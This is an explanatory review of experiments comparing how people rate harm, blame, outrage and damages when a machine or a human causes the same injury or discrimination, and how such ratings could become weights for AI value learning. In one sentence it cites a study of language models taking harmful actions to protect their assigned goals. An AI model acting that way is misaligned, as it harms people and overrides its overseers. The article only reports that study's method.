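# Harm severity ratings when a machine rather than a human causes the harm

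## What a harm rating measures and how the agent is varied

A harm severity rating is a person's judgment of how harmful an act or its outcome was, usually given as a point on a numbered scale. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have collected these ratings for pairs of stories that differ only in whether a person or a machine, such as a robot, an algorithm or another AI system, causes the injury. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) contains dozens of such pairs. In the human version of one pair, a driver for a supermarket chain swerves on a windy day to avoid a falling tree, loses control and seriously injures a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The machine version differs only in that a driverless car swerves.

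A pedestrian's injury is the same whether a human or a machine causes it. Finding out whether people also rate it the same takes careful testing, because "how bad was that?" can mean at least five different things.

### Five questions about one accident

Hidalgo and colleagues measured harm severity by asking raters whether the action was harmful, with answers from "not harmful at all" to "extremely harmful". Because the question is about the action rather than the injury, raters may interpret it slightly differently. One may think of the pedestrian's condition, and another of how dangerous it is to swerve at all.

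A wrongness rating instead measures how morally wrong the act was. The scale here ran from "extremely wrong" to "extremely right", so it had a neutral midpoint, which the harm scale lacked. When Hidalgo and colleagues later converted both to a range from 0 to 1, a wrongness score of 0.5 meant "neither wrong nor right", while a harm score of 0.5 meant halfway to extreme harm, so it makes no sense to compare the two scores directly.

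Perceived intent is how far raters think the agent meant to do what it did. This is hard to judge even in the falling-tree case, since the driver meant to swerve but didn't mean to hit anyone. Hidalgo and colleagues raise a further difficulty for machines. If engineers design a car to protect its occupant at all costs, and it hits a pedestrian while doing so, the system had the goal of protecting the occupant but not of injuring the pedestrian. Raters have to decide for themselves whether "intentional" refers to the protection or the injury.

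Blame is a judgement of an agent for its part in a harm, not of the harm itself. Raters are usually asked some version of "how much blame does the driver deserve?" Hidalgo and colleagues instead asked how responsible the agent was, which is a poor substitute. Malle (2021) points out in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychology, that "responsible" can mean causing something, having a duty, being capable of moral decisions or deserving blame. A rater can consistently hold a driverless car fully responsible in the causal sense and think it absurd to blame a car.

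The last kind of judgement is permissibility, which concerns whether an agent may make a decision or carry out an act. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked people whether it is permissible to divert a runaway mine train onto a side rail, killing one miner, when otherwise four will die. In the falling-tree case, the equivalent question would be whether a driver may swerve towards a sidewalk to avoid a tree. As Malle notes, people usually judge permissibility before the act, about something an agent would do on purpose, and they tend to give a yes-or-no answer. Permissibility judgements therefore suit dilemmas well but are a poor fit for accidents, which are not intended.

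### Where the answers come apart

Hidalgo and colleagues use two stories about office rivals to show how harm differs from wrongness. In the first, Bob knows that Alice has a severe peanut allergy and stirs peanut butter into her soup, but she accidentally drops the soup and goes out for lunch. In the second, Bob has never heard of the allergy. Alice asks him to fetch lunch, he brings back peanut butter sandwiches, and she spends several days in hospital. The sandwiches cause far more harm, but tampering with the soup is more wrong, and a prosecutor could call it attempted murder.

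Ratings of wrongness and blame also depend on different things. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments going back to work by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in 2008. In that work, ratings of wrongness depended chiefly on what the agent wanted and believed, whether or not any harm followed. Ratings of blame and punishment depended on those things too, but they also rose with the damage. Part of the rise occurs because people who read about a worse outcome infer that the agent was more careless, and part remains after researchers control for perceived carelessness. Researchers who ask only about blame therefore cannot tell how much of the rating reflects the injury itself.

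The difference between "wrong" and "impermissible" is harder to establish. Malle describes an experiment with a similar train dilemma, in which 65% of one group called throwing the switch permissible. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of a comparable group should have called it wrong, and 49% did. But other researchers have found nearly identical ratings for words such as "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy". Malle replies that those studies asked every question after the deed and on a rating scale, which would push people to read all the questions alike. That is plausible, though Malle concedes that no one has yet done a full comparison.

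People's answers are inconsistent even among questions about permissibility. Of Chen and Xie's 1,002 American participants, 89 (about 9%) answered that the agent should divert the train and also that diverting it was impermissible. Those two answers contradict each other in formal logic. Because some participants gave both, there is reason not to treat two differently worded questions as one measure.

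Malle's review also includes evidence that the agent's identity can affect how people rate a deed even when no machine is involved. A researcher asked people about a theft of clothing worth $1,000, committed by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. The thief's closeness to the rater affected how *bad* the theft seemed, but not how *morally wrong* it seemed. (Kupfer and colleagues cite other studies in which people find the misdeeds of friends and relatives less wrong, so the result for wrongness may not hold up.) Badness is the closest concept to harmfulness in Malle's scheme, though not quite the same. It is a general evaluation that people can apply to anything, including unintended outcomes.

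### Changing the agent and nothing else

To measure how severely people rate harm caused by machines, researchers use vignette experiments, in which people judge short written cases whose details the researcher varies at random. Here, the researcher varies the agent type, which is whether the text describes a human or a machine as causing the harm. Hidalgo and colleagues wrote each story once, with a slot for "driver" or "driverless car", and recruited 5,904 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 150 to 200 people read each version.

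Participants were randomly assigned to read about either a human or a machine, so people who distrust technology, harsh raters and lenient raters were each equally likely to be in either group. If the groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the change in wording is the likely cause. The human group also provides a baseline. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo argues that people tend to measure AI against perfection, when the useful comparison is with a human who does the same thing with the same result.

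Jhangiani, Chiang and colleagues, in *Experimental Design*, define a between-subjects experiment as one in which each participant sees only one level of whatever the researcher is varying. In a within-subjects experiment, each participant sees every level. If everyone rates both the driver and the driverless car, each person's ratings can be compared with each other, so it doesn't matter that some people rate everything high. But a rater who sees both stories can guess what the study is about, and may repeat the same number to look consistent. Hidalgo and colleagues used separate groups so that seeing one version could not affect answers to another.

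Even with random assignment, separate groups may interpret a rating scale differently. In a famous 1999 demonstration, people rated how large a number is on a scale from 1 to 10, and those who saw only the number 9 rated it larger than others rated 221. *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) showed that this particular result was an accident of the scale, since many people who saw 9 answered "9". On an unnumbered slider, 221 was rated larger than 9. Yet on the same slider, people who saw only −2 rated it larger than others rated 2, presumably because they compared −2 with other negative numbers, among which it is fairly large.

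When separate groups rate the two accidents, a higher harm rating for the driverless car need not mean that anyone who saw both would call one worse. The group rating the human driver's accident may be thinking of the accidents human drivers have, while the other group may be thinking of how a car full of sensors ought to perform. A within-subjects version of the same study would help show whether people do consider one accident worse, though it would have the drawback already mentioned.

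Replacing a human with a machine always changes more than one word. A driverless car, for example, has engineers behind it, and some raters will think of them while others won't. Chen and Xie accounted for this by using four versions of their scenario: one with a repairman, one with a repair robot, one with a robot that the text says company engineers programmed, and one in which participants judged the engineers for programming it. Results for one description of a machine may not apply to another.

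### The agent-type effect

The quantity of interest is a subtraction:

agent-type effect = average rating with a machine as agent − average rating with a human as agent

with the rest of the text unchanged. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that raters of the driverless car average 5.4 on a seven-point harm scale and raters of the driver average 5.0. The agent-type effect is then +0.4, and the plus sign means that the machine's version drew the higher harm rating. It pays to check which way a scale runs before reading the sign. In their charts of individual stories Hidalgo and colleagues plot the moral question so that lower means more wrong, and in their later statistical models higher means more wrong.

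The same subtraction works for yes-or-no questions. Chen and Xie code "permissible" as 1 and "impermissible" as 0, so each group's average is the share who answered "permissible", and the difference between groups is in percentage points. Statisticians call this difference an average treatment effect. In a between-subjects study, each person judges only one type of agent, so the study can't measure the effect on any individual. An average effect of zero could mean that nobody cares who the agent is, or that half the raters are harder on machines and half are harder on people.

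Raw differences depend on the scale, so researchers often report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly how far individual answers typically fall from their average). In the experiments by Leong and colleagues, averages of 6.10 and 4.51 gave a *d* of 0.52, which is medium-sized by convention. Averages of 2.18 and 0.29 were only slightly further apart but gave a large *d* of 1.39 because the individual answers varied much less.

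With 175 people per version of a story, a 99% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) extends about 0.27 on either side of the estimated *d*. An effect of 0.2 is conventionally called "small", so a single pair of vignettes cannot reliably distinguish a small effect of agent type from no effect. Patterns across many stories are therefore more trustworthy than the result from any one story.

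### From ratings to weights

This has a practical use outside psychology, because an AI system that must trade one harm against another needs weights, numbers that set how much of one harm outweighs a given amount of the other. Some benchmarks already include such weights. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark for medical advice from AI systems, counts mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24. *HALF* (2025), a benchmark for fairness in language models, weights mild, moderate and severe areas of application 1:2:3. Neither set of weights is meant to guide a system's decisions. If they were used that way, a system with the medical weights would accept ten mild harms to avoid one severe harm (10 is less than 24), while a system with the fairness weights would accept the severe harm to avoid the ten mild ones (3 is less than 10).

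Because the numbers matter so much, there is good reason to collect them from the public rather than let a designer choose them. This is one form of value learning, which means training an AI system to infer what people value from their judgements, choices or behaviour. The collected ratings or choices are the judgement data. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built an early dataset of everyday moral scenarios, hoping that a model able to predict widespread moral judgements could help to steer chatbots and other systems. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) describes a more direct use, in which people gave each of various actions a single morality rating and the researchers used those ratings as the reward for a learning agent. A single morality rating is convenient, but it isn't a severity weight, because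 an action that hurt nobody, such as Bob's peanut soup, can still be rated very immoral.

Choices can replace ratings. If people repeatedly say which of two harms is worse, a Bradley–Terry model can place all the harms on one line. It gives each harm *j* a position *v<sub>j</sub>* and assumes that

P(harm *i* judged worse than harm *j*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*v<sub>i</sub>* − *v<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>)

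so that two harms at the same point split the vote evenly, and a gap of 1 means that about 73% of choices go to the worse one. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), researchers used this method to recover a severity scale from a language model's own choices between harms. The positions show order and spacing. They do not show how many mild injuries equal a severe one, and neither does a seven-point scale, on which a 6 need not be twice as bad as a 3. Turning either into weights takes a further assumption about what the distances mean.

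If the judgement data include both versions of the falling-tree story and the driverless car's version draws higher harm ratings, a system that learned from that version would give a pedestrian's injury more weight than one that learned from the driver's version. It would also sacrifice more of everything else to prevent the injury, even though the pedestrian would be no worse off. By default, a weight that is supposed to represent how bad an injury is should not change merely because the named agent changes. If it changes for that reason alone, the data contain an agent-type confound.

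There can be reasons to depart from the default. Chen and Xie question the assumption that humans and AI systems should answer to the same moral criteria, and they set separate standards for how a person ought to act, how a machine ought to act and how a designer ought to program it. But these standards are for conduct, so they are closer to permissibility than to severity. Someone could think that a self-driving car must not swerve where a frightened driver may, and still rate the pedestrian's injury as equally severe in both cases.

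## Whether the same injury is rated as worse when a machine causes it

Most of the studies that measure severity find that people rate an injury as worse when a machine causes it. The difference is usually small and comes mainly from stories about accidents, most of which involve cars. How seriously to take it depends a good deal on whether the researchers asked participants for a rating on a scale, a sum of money, or a choice between different sets of deaths.

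### Crashes on a rating scale

In Liu, Du and Xu (2019), participants read about an accident involving either a self-driving car or a human-driven one. According to the summary in Rachlinski and Wistrich's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), participants reacted more negatively to the self-driving car's accident, rated it as more serious and found it less acceptable. They reacted more harshly even when the self-driving car had not caused the accident, so they can't simply have assumed that the machine made a more foolish mistake. They also rated the self-driving car's accident as more serious than the human-driven car's when the victim died. Since the victim's condition was the same in both cases, the ratings must have reflected something else, perhaps the prospect of the same fault in every other car with the same software.

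Liu and Du (2022) described a crash involving a semi-automated car, in which a human driver and an automated system share control, and attributed it to the driver in one version and the automation in the other. Because the car was the same in both versions, a reader who dislikes driverless cars in general would dislike it equally in each. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports that participants judged the crash more severe and less acceptable when the automation caused it, whether or not the victim survived. They also thought the victim should get more compensation in that case.

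*Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from one of these experiments, numbered 2b, in which 325 Chinese participants read a news report of a fatal crash. Participants rated their negative feeling about the accident from 1 (very low) to 10 (very high). Those who read about a machine's crash averaged 7.81 and those who read about a human's averaged 7.04, an agent-type effect of +0.77 (Cohen's *d* = 0.42). The difference was smaller for blame (7.92 against 7.42, *d* = 0.27) and for how far the agent had caused the death (7.90 against 7.22, *d* = 0.36). The feeling question was worded the same for everyone, but the machine version of the other two asked about "the automated driving system and its manufacturer", so some participants may have given a higher number because there was also a company to blame.

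Hidalgo and colleagues collected harm ratings for four accidents set off by bad luck, each involving either a supermarket chain's driver or its driverless car. In two, a pedestrian or a dog runs out in front of the vehicle on a sunny day. In the other two, the vehicle swerves away from a falling tree, with a pedestrian on the sidewalk in one and a dog in the other. The driverless car got the higher harm rating in all four accidents. The gap was slight except when the vehicle swerved away from the tree and seriously injured the pedestrian, where it was much clearer.

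With only one story per combination, we can't tell what caused that exception. A large gap may require both a hurt pedestrian and a swerve, since the sunny-day story also has a hurt pedestrian and the windy story with the dog also has a swerve, yet neither produced a large gap. But the pedestrian by the tree also has the worst injury of the four, which could explain the gap instead. Each of the mild gaps is weak evidence on its own. Four gaps in the same direction are better evidence, but if agent type made no difference, all four would still point the same way by chance at least one time in eight.

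### Harm outside driving

A tsunami scenario written by Hidalgo and colleagues gives a better idea of when the gap appears. A wave is heading for a town of 10,000 people, and a politician or an algorithm has to choose between two plans. One will certainly save half the town. The other is to try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. Both plans save 5,000 people on average. The scenario has three endings: the evacuation fails, the evacuation succeeds, or the decision-maker chooses the certain plan.

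When the gamble failed, people rated the algorithm's action as more harmful and less moral than the politician's. They considered the two equally intentional, so a difference in perceived intent can't explain this gap. When the gamble succeeded, they liked the politician more and thought the politician's choice more moral. When the decision-maker played safe, they rated the algorithm and the politician about equally on harm and morality. Versions with a forest fire and a hurricane gave similar results.

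The safe choice left half the town to die, yet it produced no gap between ratings of the algorithm and the politician. This suggests that people don't simply think deaths are worse when a machine has decided on them. They seem to blame the algorithm more for taking a risk that fails. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that the politician gets credit for trying to save everyone, while the algorithm looks like a defective system. They also point to algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm quickly after seeing it make a mistake. But losing a gamble with even odds isn't a mistake in any ordinary sense, because the algorithm that failed made the same decision as the one that succeeded.

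The harm gap also appears when nobody is injured. In another story, an excavator digs through an unmarked grave, and people rated this as more harmful when the excavator was autonomous than when a person drove it. When a separate group picked words to describe the story, about 40% of their choices concerned purity (such as "indecent") and about 20% concerned harm. So at least some people who are asked whether the action was harmful are thinking of sacrilege.

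People mostly judged offensive content the same way whether a human or a machine produced it. Hidalgo and colleagues had people judge a blasphemous comedy sketch and a theatre piece in which naked actors urinate on stage, each the work of either a person or an AI system. Views differed on intent, who was responsible and who should be replaced, but not much on anything else. For three advertisements that caused public outrage, people disliked the human and the AI marketer about equally and didn't think either had acted more morally. They judged a human songwriter who plagiarised lesser-known artists slightly more harshly than an AI songwriter who did the same. If people disliked machines in general, they would have judged the machines more harshly in these stories too.

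### Damages for an identical injury

All these results come from rating scales, and people rating an injury caused by a machine may interpret the scale differently from a separate group rating the same injury caused by a human. Sums of money are less open to differing interpretation because a dollar is worth the same whoever pays it.

Jeffrey Rachlinski, a law professor, and Andrew Wistrich, a retired federal magistrate judge, gave a short case to 436 American and Canadian trial judges at conferences. In the case, a taxi hit a 31-year-old programmer in a crosswalk after a flash of light off a mirrored building fooled the driver's eyes in one version and the self-driving car's sensors in the other. Two years later he still has a stiff neck, headaches that are sometimes debilitating and a hand that goes numb when he types for too long. The same taxi company is the defendant in both versions.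 It has accepted full liability, and the two sides have settled the medical bills and lost wages, so the judge only has to set the amount for pain and suffering. The judges also read that self-driving and human-driven cars have similar accident rates.

About a fifth of the judges in each group gave no figure, and many of them said they had too little information. Rachlinski and Wistrich report the other judges' answers as follows.

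| | Self-driving taxi | Human-driven taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who gave a figure | 172 | 167 |
| Mean award | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 10th percentile | $10,000 | $0 |
| 90th percentile | $1,000,000 | $750,000 |
| Awards of nothing | 9 | 21 |
| Awards of $1 million or more | 23 | 15 |

Judges awarded the self-driving taxi's victim an average of $74,000 (29%) more than the human driver's victim. The median award was $100,000 in both groups, so the difference comes from the lowest and highest awards. In the self-driving group, fewer judges awarded nothing, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.04), and more awarded $1 million or above, though that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.23).

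A few huge awards can swing an average, so Rachlinski and Wistrich ran their main test on the fourth root of each award, which shrinks the large ones. They used a Tobit regression, a method for data in which many answers pile up at a limit, here zero. The type of driver had a significant effect (*p* = 0.007). The average fourth root was 3.28 for the self-driving taxi and 3.00 for the human-driven one. If the awards were measured in thousands of dollars, as the size of these numbers suggests, the averages correspond to about $116,000 and $81,000. Rachlinski and Wistrich chose the fourth root because it brought the awards closest to a bell curve. That is a sensible reason, but a replication with the analysis fixed in advance would be welcome.

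The effect was much larger among judges who identified as Republicans than among Democrats. Republicans awarded an average of $365,000 against the self-driving taxi and $172,000 against the human-driven one, while Democrats awarded $430,000 and $409,000. This difference between the parties may not hold up, because there were only 86 Republicans and 135 Democrats and it only just reached significance. If it does hold up, the average effect across all judges does not accurately describe either party.

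The judges may really have thought the injury was worse, because they could have imagined a harder impact. Human drivers often brake at the last moment, whereas a car that has failed to detect anyone does not. But the text described the injuries in detail and in identical words. The defendant's wealth can't explain the difference, because the defendant was the same company in both cases.

A more troublesome possibility is that the awards include some punishment. Compensation is supposed to depend only on the loss, but Rachlinski and Wistrich cite research in which mock jurors awarded more compensation when they thought the defendant more culpable. In another of their own experiments, judges put more fault on a self-driving taxi than on a human-driven one. The 531 judges read about a jaywalking pedestrian who glanced at her phone just as the taxi drove into her, and they divided the fault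 between her and the taxi company. The company's share averaged 52% with a self-driving taxi and 43% with a human driver. The difference matters in practice because, in the states concerned, a plaintiff who is more at fault than the defendant recovers nothing. With the self-driving taxi, 67% of the judges put at least half the fault on the company, compared with 51% for the human driver.

Any comparison between a machine and a human depends partly on which human people have in mind. Most people in the human-driver group read about a named driver. They assigned the company 39% of the fault when the driver was Brad, 43% when it was DeShawn and 47% when it was Bonnie. The company's share was 13 percentage points higher for the self-driving car than for Brad, but only 5 points higher than for Bonnie, a difference that was not statistically significant.

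In the damages experiment, the company had already conceded liability, so fault should not have affected the awards, but judges may have considered it anyway. Dollar amounts are also a less firm measure of harm than they seem, because there is no standard way to convert headaches into money. The median award for the same injury was $250,000 among the New York judges and $50,000 among the Ohio judges. The main test accounted for such differences between groups of judges, but they suggest that a judge's award reflects a good deal besides the plaintiff's neck injury.

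### Deaths traded against deaths

Counting deaths avoids the exchange-rate problem. Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2020), in *Death by automation*, surveyed 412 people in and around The Hague and Delft in 2018, approaching them near public car parks. Respondents imagined the Netherlands in 2045, with fully automated vehicles making up about half of the traffic, and chose six times among three transport policies. Each policy came with four numbers:

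- deaths per year caused by conventional cars (250 to 400)
- deaths per year caused by technical failures of automated cars, such as a software bug (50 to 200)
- deaths per year caused by deliberate misuse of automated cars, such as hacking (0 to 90)
- the average cut in travel time (0 to 30%)

Each respondent saw all the kinds of death side by side, in the same unit, and didn't have to rate how bad any of them was, so there was no scale for two groups to interpret differently. Respondents who wanted fewer deaths from automated cars often had to accept more deaths from conventional ones or a longer journey, whereas a rating scale lets people call one death worse than another without giving anything up.

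The researchers assumed that each policy has an overall attractiveness *V*, where

*V* = *βC* + (1 + *λ<sub>T</sub>*)*βT* + (1 + *λ<sub>M</sub>*)*βM* + *τR*

Here *C* is the number of deaths from conventional cars, *T* the number from technical failures, *M* the number from misuse and *R* the percentage cut in travel time. The coefficient *β* is negative because each death makes a policy less attractive. If people count all deaths alike, both *λ*s are zero. A *λ* of 0.5 means that one death of that kind counts as much as one and a half deaths from conventional cars. The chance that someone picks a policy is e<sup>*V*</sup> for that policy divided by the sum of e<sup>*V*</sup> over all three. With only two options, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section. But here the number of deaths is part of the model, so the weights are ratios.

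Among the 197 people in the main experiment, *β* was −0.009, *λ<sub>T</sub>* was 0.54 and *λ<sub>M</sub>* was 1.22. A death from a technical failure therefore counted as much as 1.54 deaths from conventional cars, and a death from misuse as much as 2.22. The 95% interval for the 1.54 figure, calculated from the standard errors, is about 1.3 to 1.8.

On these figures, the average respondent would be indifferent between 100 deaths from technical failures (software bugs) and 154 from conventional cars. If two policies differed only in that one caused 100 deaths from technical failures and the other caused 100 from conventional cars, the model predicts that about 62% of people would choose the second. A 10% cut in travel time made up for roughly 35 deaths a year from conventional cars, or 23 from technical failures.

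The Netherlands had around 600 road deaths a year at the time, all from conventional cars. If automated cars replaced them all and the weights stayed the same, technical failures would have to kill fewer than about 390 people a year (600 ÷ 1.54), a drop of about 35%, for the public to see an improvement. Amnon Shashua, a maker of self-driving technology, had claimed that the public would demand a thousandfold improvement. Huang and colleagues conclude that halving deaths would be enough. Their weights support this if technical failures cause all the deaths, since 300 × 1.54 = 462, which is below 600, but not if hackers cause them all, since 300 × 2.22 = 666. The conclusion holds as long as misuse accounts for no more than about two-thirds of the deaths.

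The 2.22 is a poor measure of how much it matters whether a machine or a human caused the death, though, because a hacker is human. People may well give deaths from hacking more weight because someone meant harm, and the survey had no comparable category for drivers who run people over on purpose. The 1.54 is a better measure, although it compares one cause, technical failure, with conventional crashes of every kind.

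Deaths from technical failure may also have been weighted at 1.54 largely because the cause was new, rather than because a machine was involved. Before choosing, people in the main experiment saw the current figures of 600 deaths from conventional cars and none from automated ones. Any new cause of death starts at zero, and going from zero deaths to ten is more striking than going from 600 to 610. Another 215 people instead saw a forecast for 2045, attributed to an expert, such as 300 deaths from conventional cars, 110 from technical failures and 80 from misuse. In this group, the weight of a death from misuse was 1.71, compared with 2.22 in the main experiment, and the weight of a death from technical failure was 1.12, which is not significantly different from 1.

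In the second group, 41% said they had not taken the forecast into account. Higher forecasts did not significantly lower the weights in the full sample, but they did once Huang and colleagues removed the people who had ignored the forecast. On those estimates, the extra weight on technical failures disappears once people expect about 100 such deaths a year. That figure is tentative, because people who pay attention to forecasts may also differ from others in other ways. The drop from 1.54 to 1.12 doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from comparing two complete, randomly assigned groups.

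Asking people directly what risk they would accept gives a much larger gap. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 549 South Koreans and 499 Chinese about either self-driving or human-driven cars. Participants said how acceptable various risks were, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The researchers then calculated which level of risk a given share of each group would accept. For deaths, self-driving cars had to be 5.5 times as safe as human-driven ones in South Korea and 4.7 times as safe in China. The ratios were lower for injuries (4.0 and 2.4) and property damage (3.5 in both countries).

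These ratios measure acceptance of a risk, and someone can refuse a risk without thinking the resulting injury is any worse. People also may not act on such answers. The death rate that half the South Korean participants would accept from ordinary cars was about an eighth of the country's actual rate, yet South Koreans still drive. Every choice Huang and colleagues' respondents made involved a hypothetical trade-off, and their ratio was far smaller. However, their sample was fairly small, well educated and from one area of the Netherlands, and nationality could account for some of the difference.

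### Negative feeling as the explanation

Liu and Du explain the harsher judgements by saying that a crash feels worse when a machine causes it, and that people judge the crash by this feeling. Psychologists call this shortcut the affect heuristic. This explanation fits experiment 2b, where the machine's crash produced more negative feeling and more blame. It also fits Liu, Du and Xu's finding that the more negative people felt about an accident, the more serious they thought it was.

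The influence could run the other way, because someone who thinks a crash is more serious will presumably also feel worse about it. Researchers randomly assign the agent but not the feelings, and a survey that measures feelings and perceived severity at about the same time can't easily show which came first.

In two further studies of acceptable risk, Liu and colleagues tested whether negative feeling or trust better explained why people accept less risk from self-driving cars. In one, 292 students at a Chinese university imagined taking a taxi driven by either a human or a self-driving system. The text gave both the safety record of the average human driver. The students rated their fear and dread, which the researchers averaged into a measure of negative feeling, and also rated their trust in the taxi's driving and how acceptable the risk of the trip was. The researchers then estimated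 how much of the difference in acceptance each factor explained. Lower trust accounted for the lower acceptance of risk, while negative feeling did not, even though the self-driving taxi aroused more of it. The other study found the same, though negative feeling helped explain why people in that study were less willing to ride in the self-driving car.

This counts against the negative-feeling account, but not decisively. Fear for oneself in a taxi is different from distress at a stranger's death, and nobody in these studies rated an injury. Two other results are stronger evidence because they concern the negative feeling itself. In a new Chinese sample, Chu and colleagues found that a machine's fatal crash drew more blame than a human's but no more negative feeling. In Qin, Zhou and Zhong's *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, 250 participants reacted to minor or severe errors by a human or an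 AI agent. The human's errors aroused stronger negative emotions at both levels of severity, which is the opposite of what the account predicts.

Negative feeling may therefore contribute to the ratings in some stories about crashes, but it can't be the general reason why people rate harm by machines as worse, because in some settings the extra feeling is absent and in others it is directed at the human. Lower trust and the rarity of deaths caused by machines are at least as plausible, and the explanations lead to different predictions. In a field experiment described by the Society for Risk Analysis, 300 people rode in a semi-automated car, and afterwards they trusted such cars more and had fewer negative feelings about them. If feeling or trust drives the severity ratings, people who have just taken such a ride should rate a machine's crash as less severe than people who haven't. If rarity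 is what matters, the ride should not affect the ratings, which will fall only as deaths caused by automated cars become more common.

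## Discrimination and other wrongs for which humans are judged more harshly

The agent-type effect usually reverses when the wrong is unfair treatment rather than a car crash. People are angrier at a biased human recruiter than at a biased algorithm, think worse of what the recruiter did, and are more willing to hold someone liable for it. It's harder to tell whether they also think the recruiter does more harm, because few experiments have measured this.

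### Unfair hiring, admissions and pay

Hidalgo and colleagues asked about discrimination using the same harmfulness question they used for accidents. In one story, a company brings in a new manager or algorithm to screen job candidates, and an audit reveals that the manager or algorithm never selects Hispanic candidates, even when they are as qualified as the others. Other stories involve biased university admissions, lower pay rises, and a squad of police officers or robots that detains innocent people from one ethnic group in disproportionate numbers. Each story came in three versions, with Hispanic, African American or Asian victims.

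Participants tended to rate the human's action as less moral than the machine's. In several stories they also rated it as more harmful, notably those about admissions and pay in which the victims were African American or Hispanic. The differences were fairly small, but this is the most direct evidence that people can rate harm as more severe when a human causes it.

In each of these stories, participants thought the human had acted more intentionally and was more responsible than the machine. Even so, they preferred to replace the biased human with another person rather than a machine, so a general preference for machines can't explain the ratings.

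Humans also got more credit for acting fairly. In matching stories, a new human or machine treated a group fairly after the previous system had discriminated against it. Participants were generally more willing to promote the human than the machine, and they judged fair police officers much more favourably than fair police robots.

### Outrage and attributed prejudice

An algorithm that Amazon developed to screen job applicants turned out to penalise résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, based eight studies on cases like this. They mostly measured moral outrage, by asking people how far they agreed that the discrimination angered, outraged and disgusted them. They did not ask in any of the studies how much harm the discrimination did.

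In the main test of outrage, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women. An audit traced the problem to the first stage of hiring, where either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm systematically gave women fewer stars than men. Outrage averaged 73.4 out of 100 for the specialist and 61.1 for the algorithm (*d* = 0.42).

Bigman and colleagues originally recruited 240 people, found a difference that fell short of significance (*p* = 0.098) and then enlarged the sample. They also added participants and retested in another of the studies. This practice makes a false positive more likely, but one is unlikely here because the effect also appeared in five replications, whose questions covered outrage and how wrong and unjust the act was. Its size ranged from *d* = 0.26, in a roughly representative British sample of 1,503, to *d* = 0.80, among 122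 people who read about racial discrimination.

Ignorance about algorithms doesn't seem to explain the lower outrage either. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, outrage was again lower for the algorithm than for the human (*d* = 0.34), and the gap was wider among those who said they knew more about AI.

Bigman and colleagues think people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates because they see it as less prejudiced than a human. They asked the 770 Americans to what extent the specialist or algorithm was sexist, was prejudiced, disliked women and didn't want to hire them for highly skilled jobs. The prejudice ratings averaged 74.7 for the specialist and 59.4 for the algorithm. The 12-point gap in outrage disappeared when the researchers statistically controlled for these ratings.

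Prejudice differs from intent. A recruiter might intentionally reject women because he expects them to leave sooner, without disliking them. Participants thought the specialist's discrimination was more intentional than the algorithm's, but when the researchers included both factors, attributed prejudice accounted for more than twice as much of the gap as perceived intent did.

This analysis can't show that attributing prejudice causes outrage, since people who are already angry may be more willing to call someone sexist. To test this, Bigman and colleagues changed how prejudiced the algorithm seemed by describing its makers. In one version, the company that programmed it was known as a hostile workplace for women and systematically paid them less. In another, the company was founded by women and paid everyone equally. The averages, on scales from 1 to 7, were as follows.

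| Who discriminated | Attributed prejudice | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from the hostile company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, makers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from the egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When the algorithm's makers were sexist, it drew as much outrage as the human. The prejudice explanation predicts this, although some participants may have been angry at the company rather than the algorithm.

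Another study avoided this problem by leaving the makers out. It described the algorithm either as a tool that computes scores or as something like a person, with its own tastes and preferences. People attributed more prejudice to the humanlike version (59.8 against 46.4 out of 100) but were no more outraged by it (51.8 against 52.1). Bigman and colleagues suggest that a humanlike description also makes people more trusting and forgiving, which cancels out the effect of the prejudice. That may be right, but they had predicted that the humanlike version would cause more outrage.

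People sometimes see more prejudice in a machine than in a human. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. If attributed prejudice drives outrage, people should be angrier at the algorithm in such cases. The usual finding that humans are judged more harshly may therefore depend on people's current beliefs about algorithms, which could change.

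The result also depends on whether people are judging the discrimination or the company behind it. In another study by Bigman and colleagues, participants first read only that a company screened applicants with an algorithm or a human. Those who read about the algorithm were more outraged at the company (an average of 23.6 out of 100, against 11.4). After participants learned of the discrimination, outrage rose less in the algorithm group, and the two averages did not differ significantly (64.5 for the algorithm and 60.2 for the human).

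When 225 men judged whether a company was legally liable for intentional discrimination, their agreement averaged 66.6 if a human had screened the applicants and 49.1 if an algorithm had. The gap is large and in the usual direction, but participants read that such lawsuits require proof of intentional prejudice, so the question was close to asking about motive again.

### Making the machine seem to have a mind

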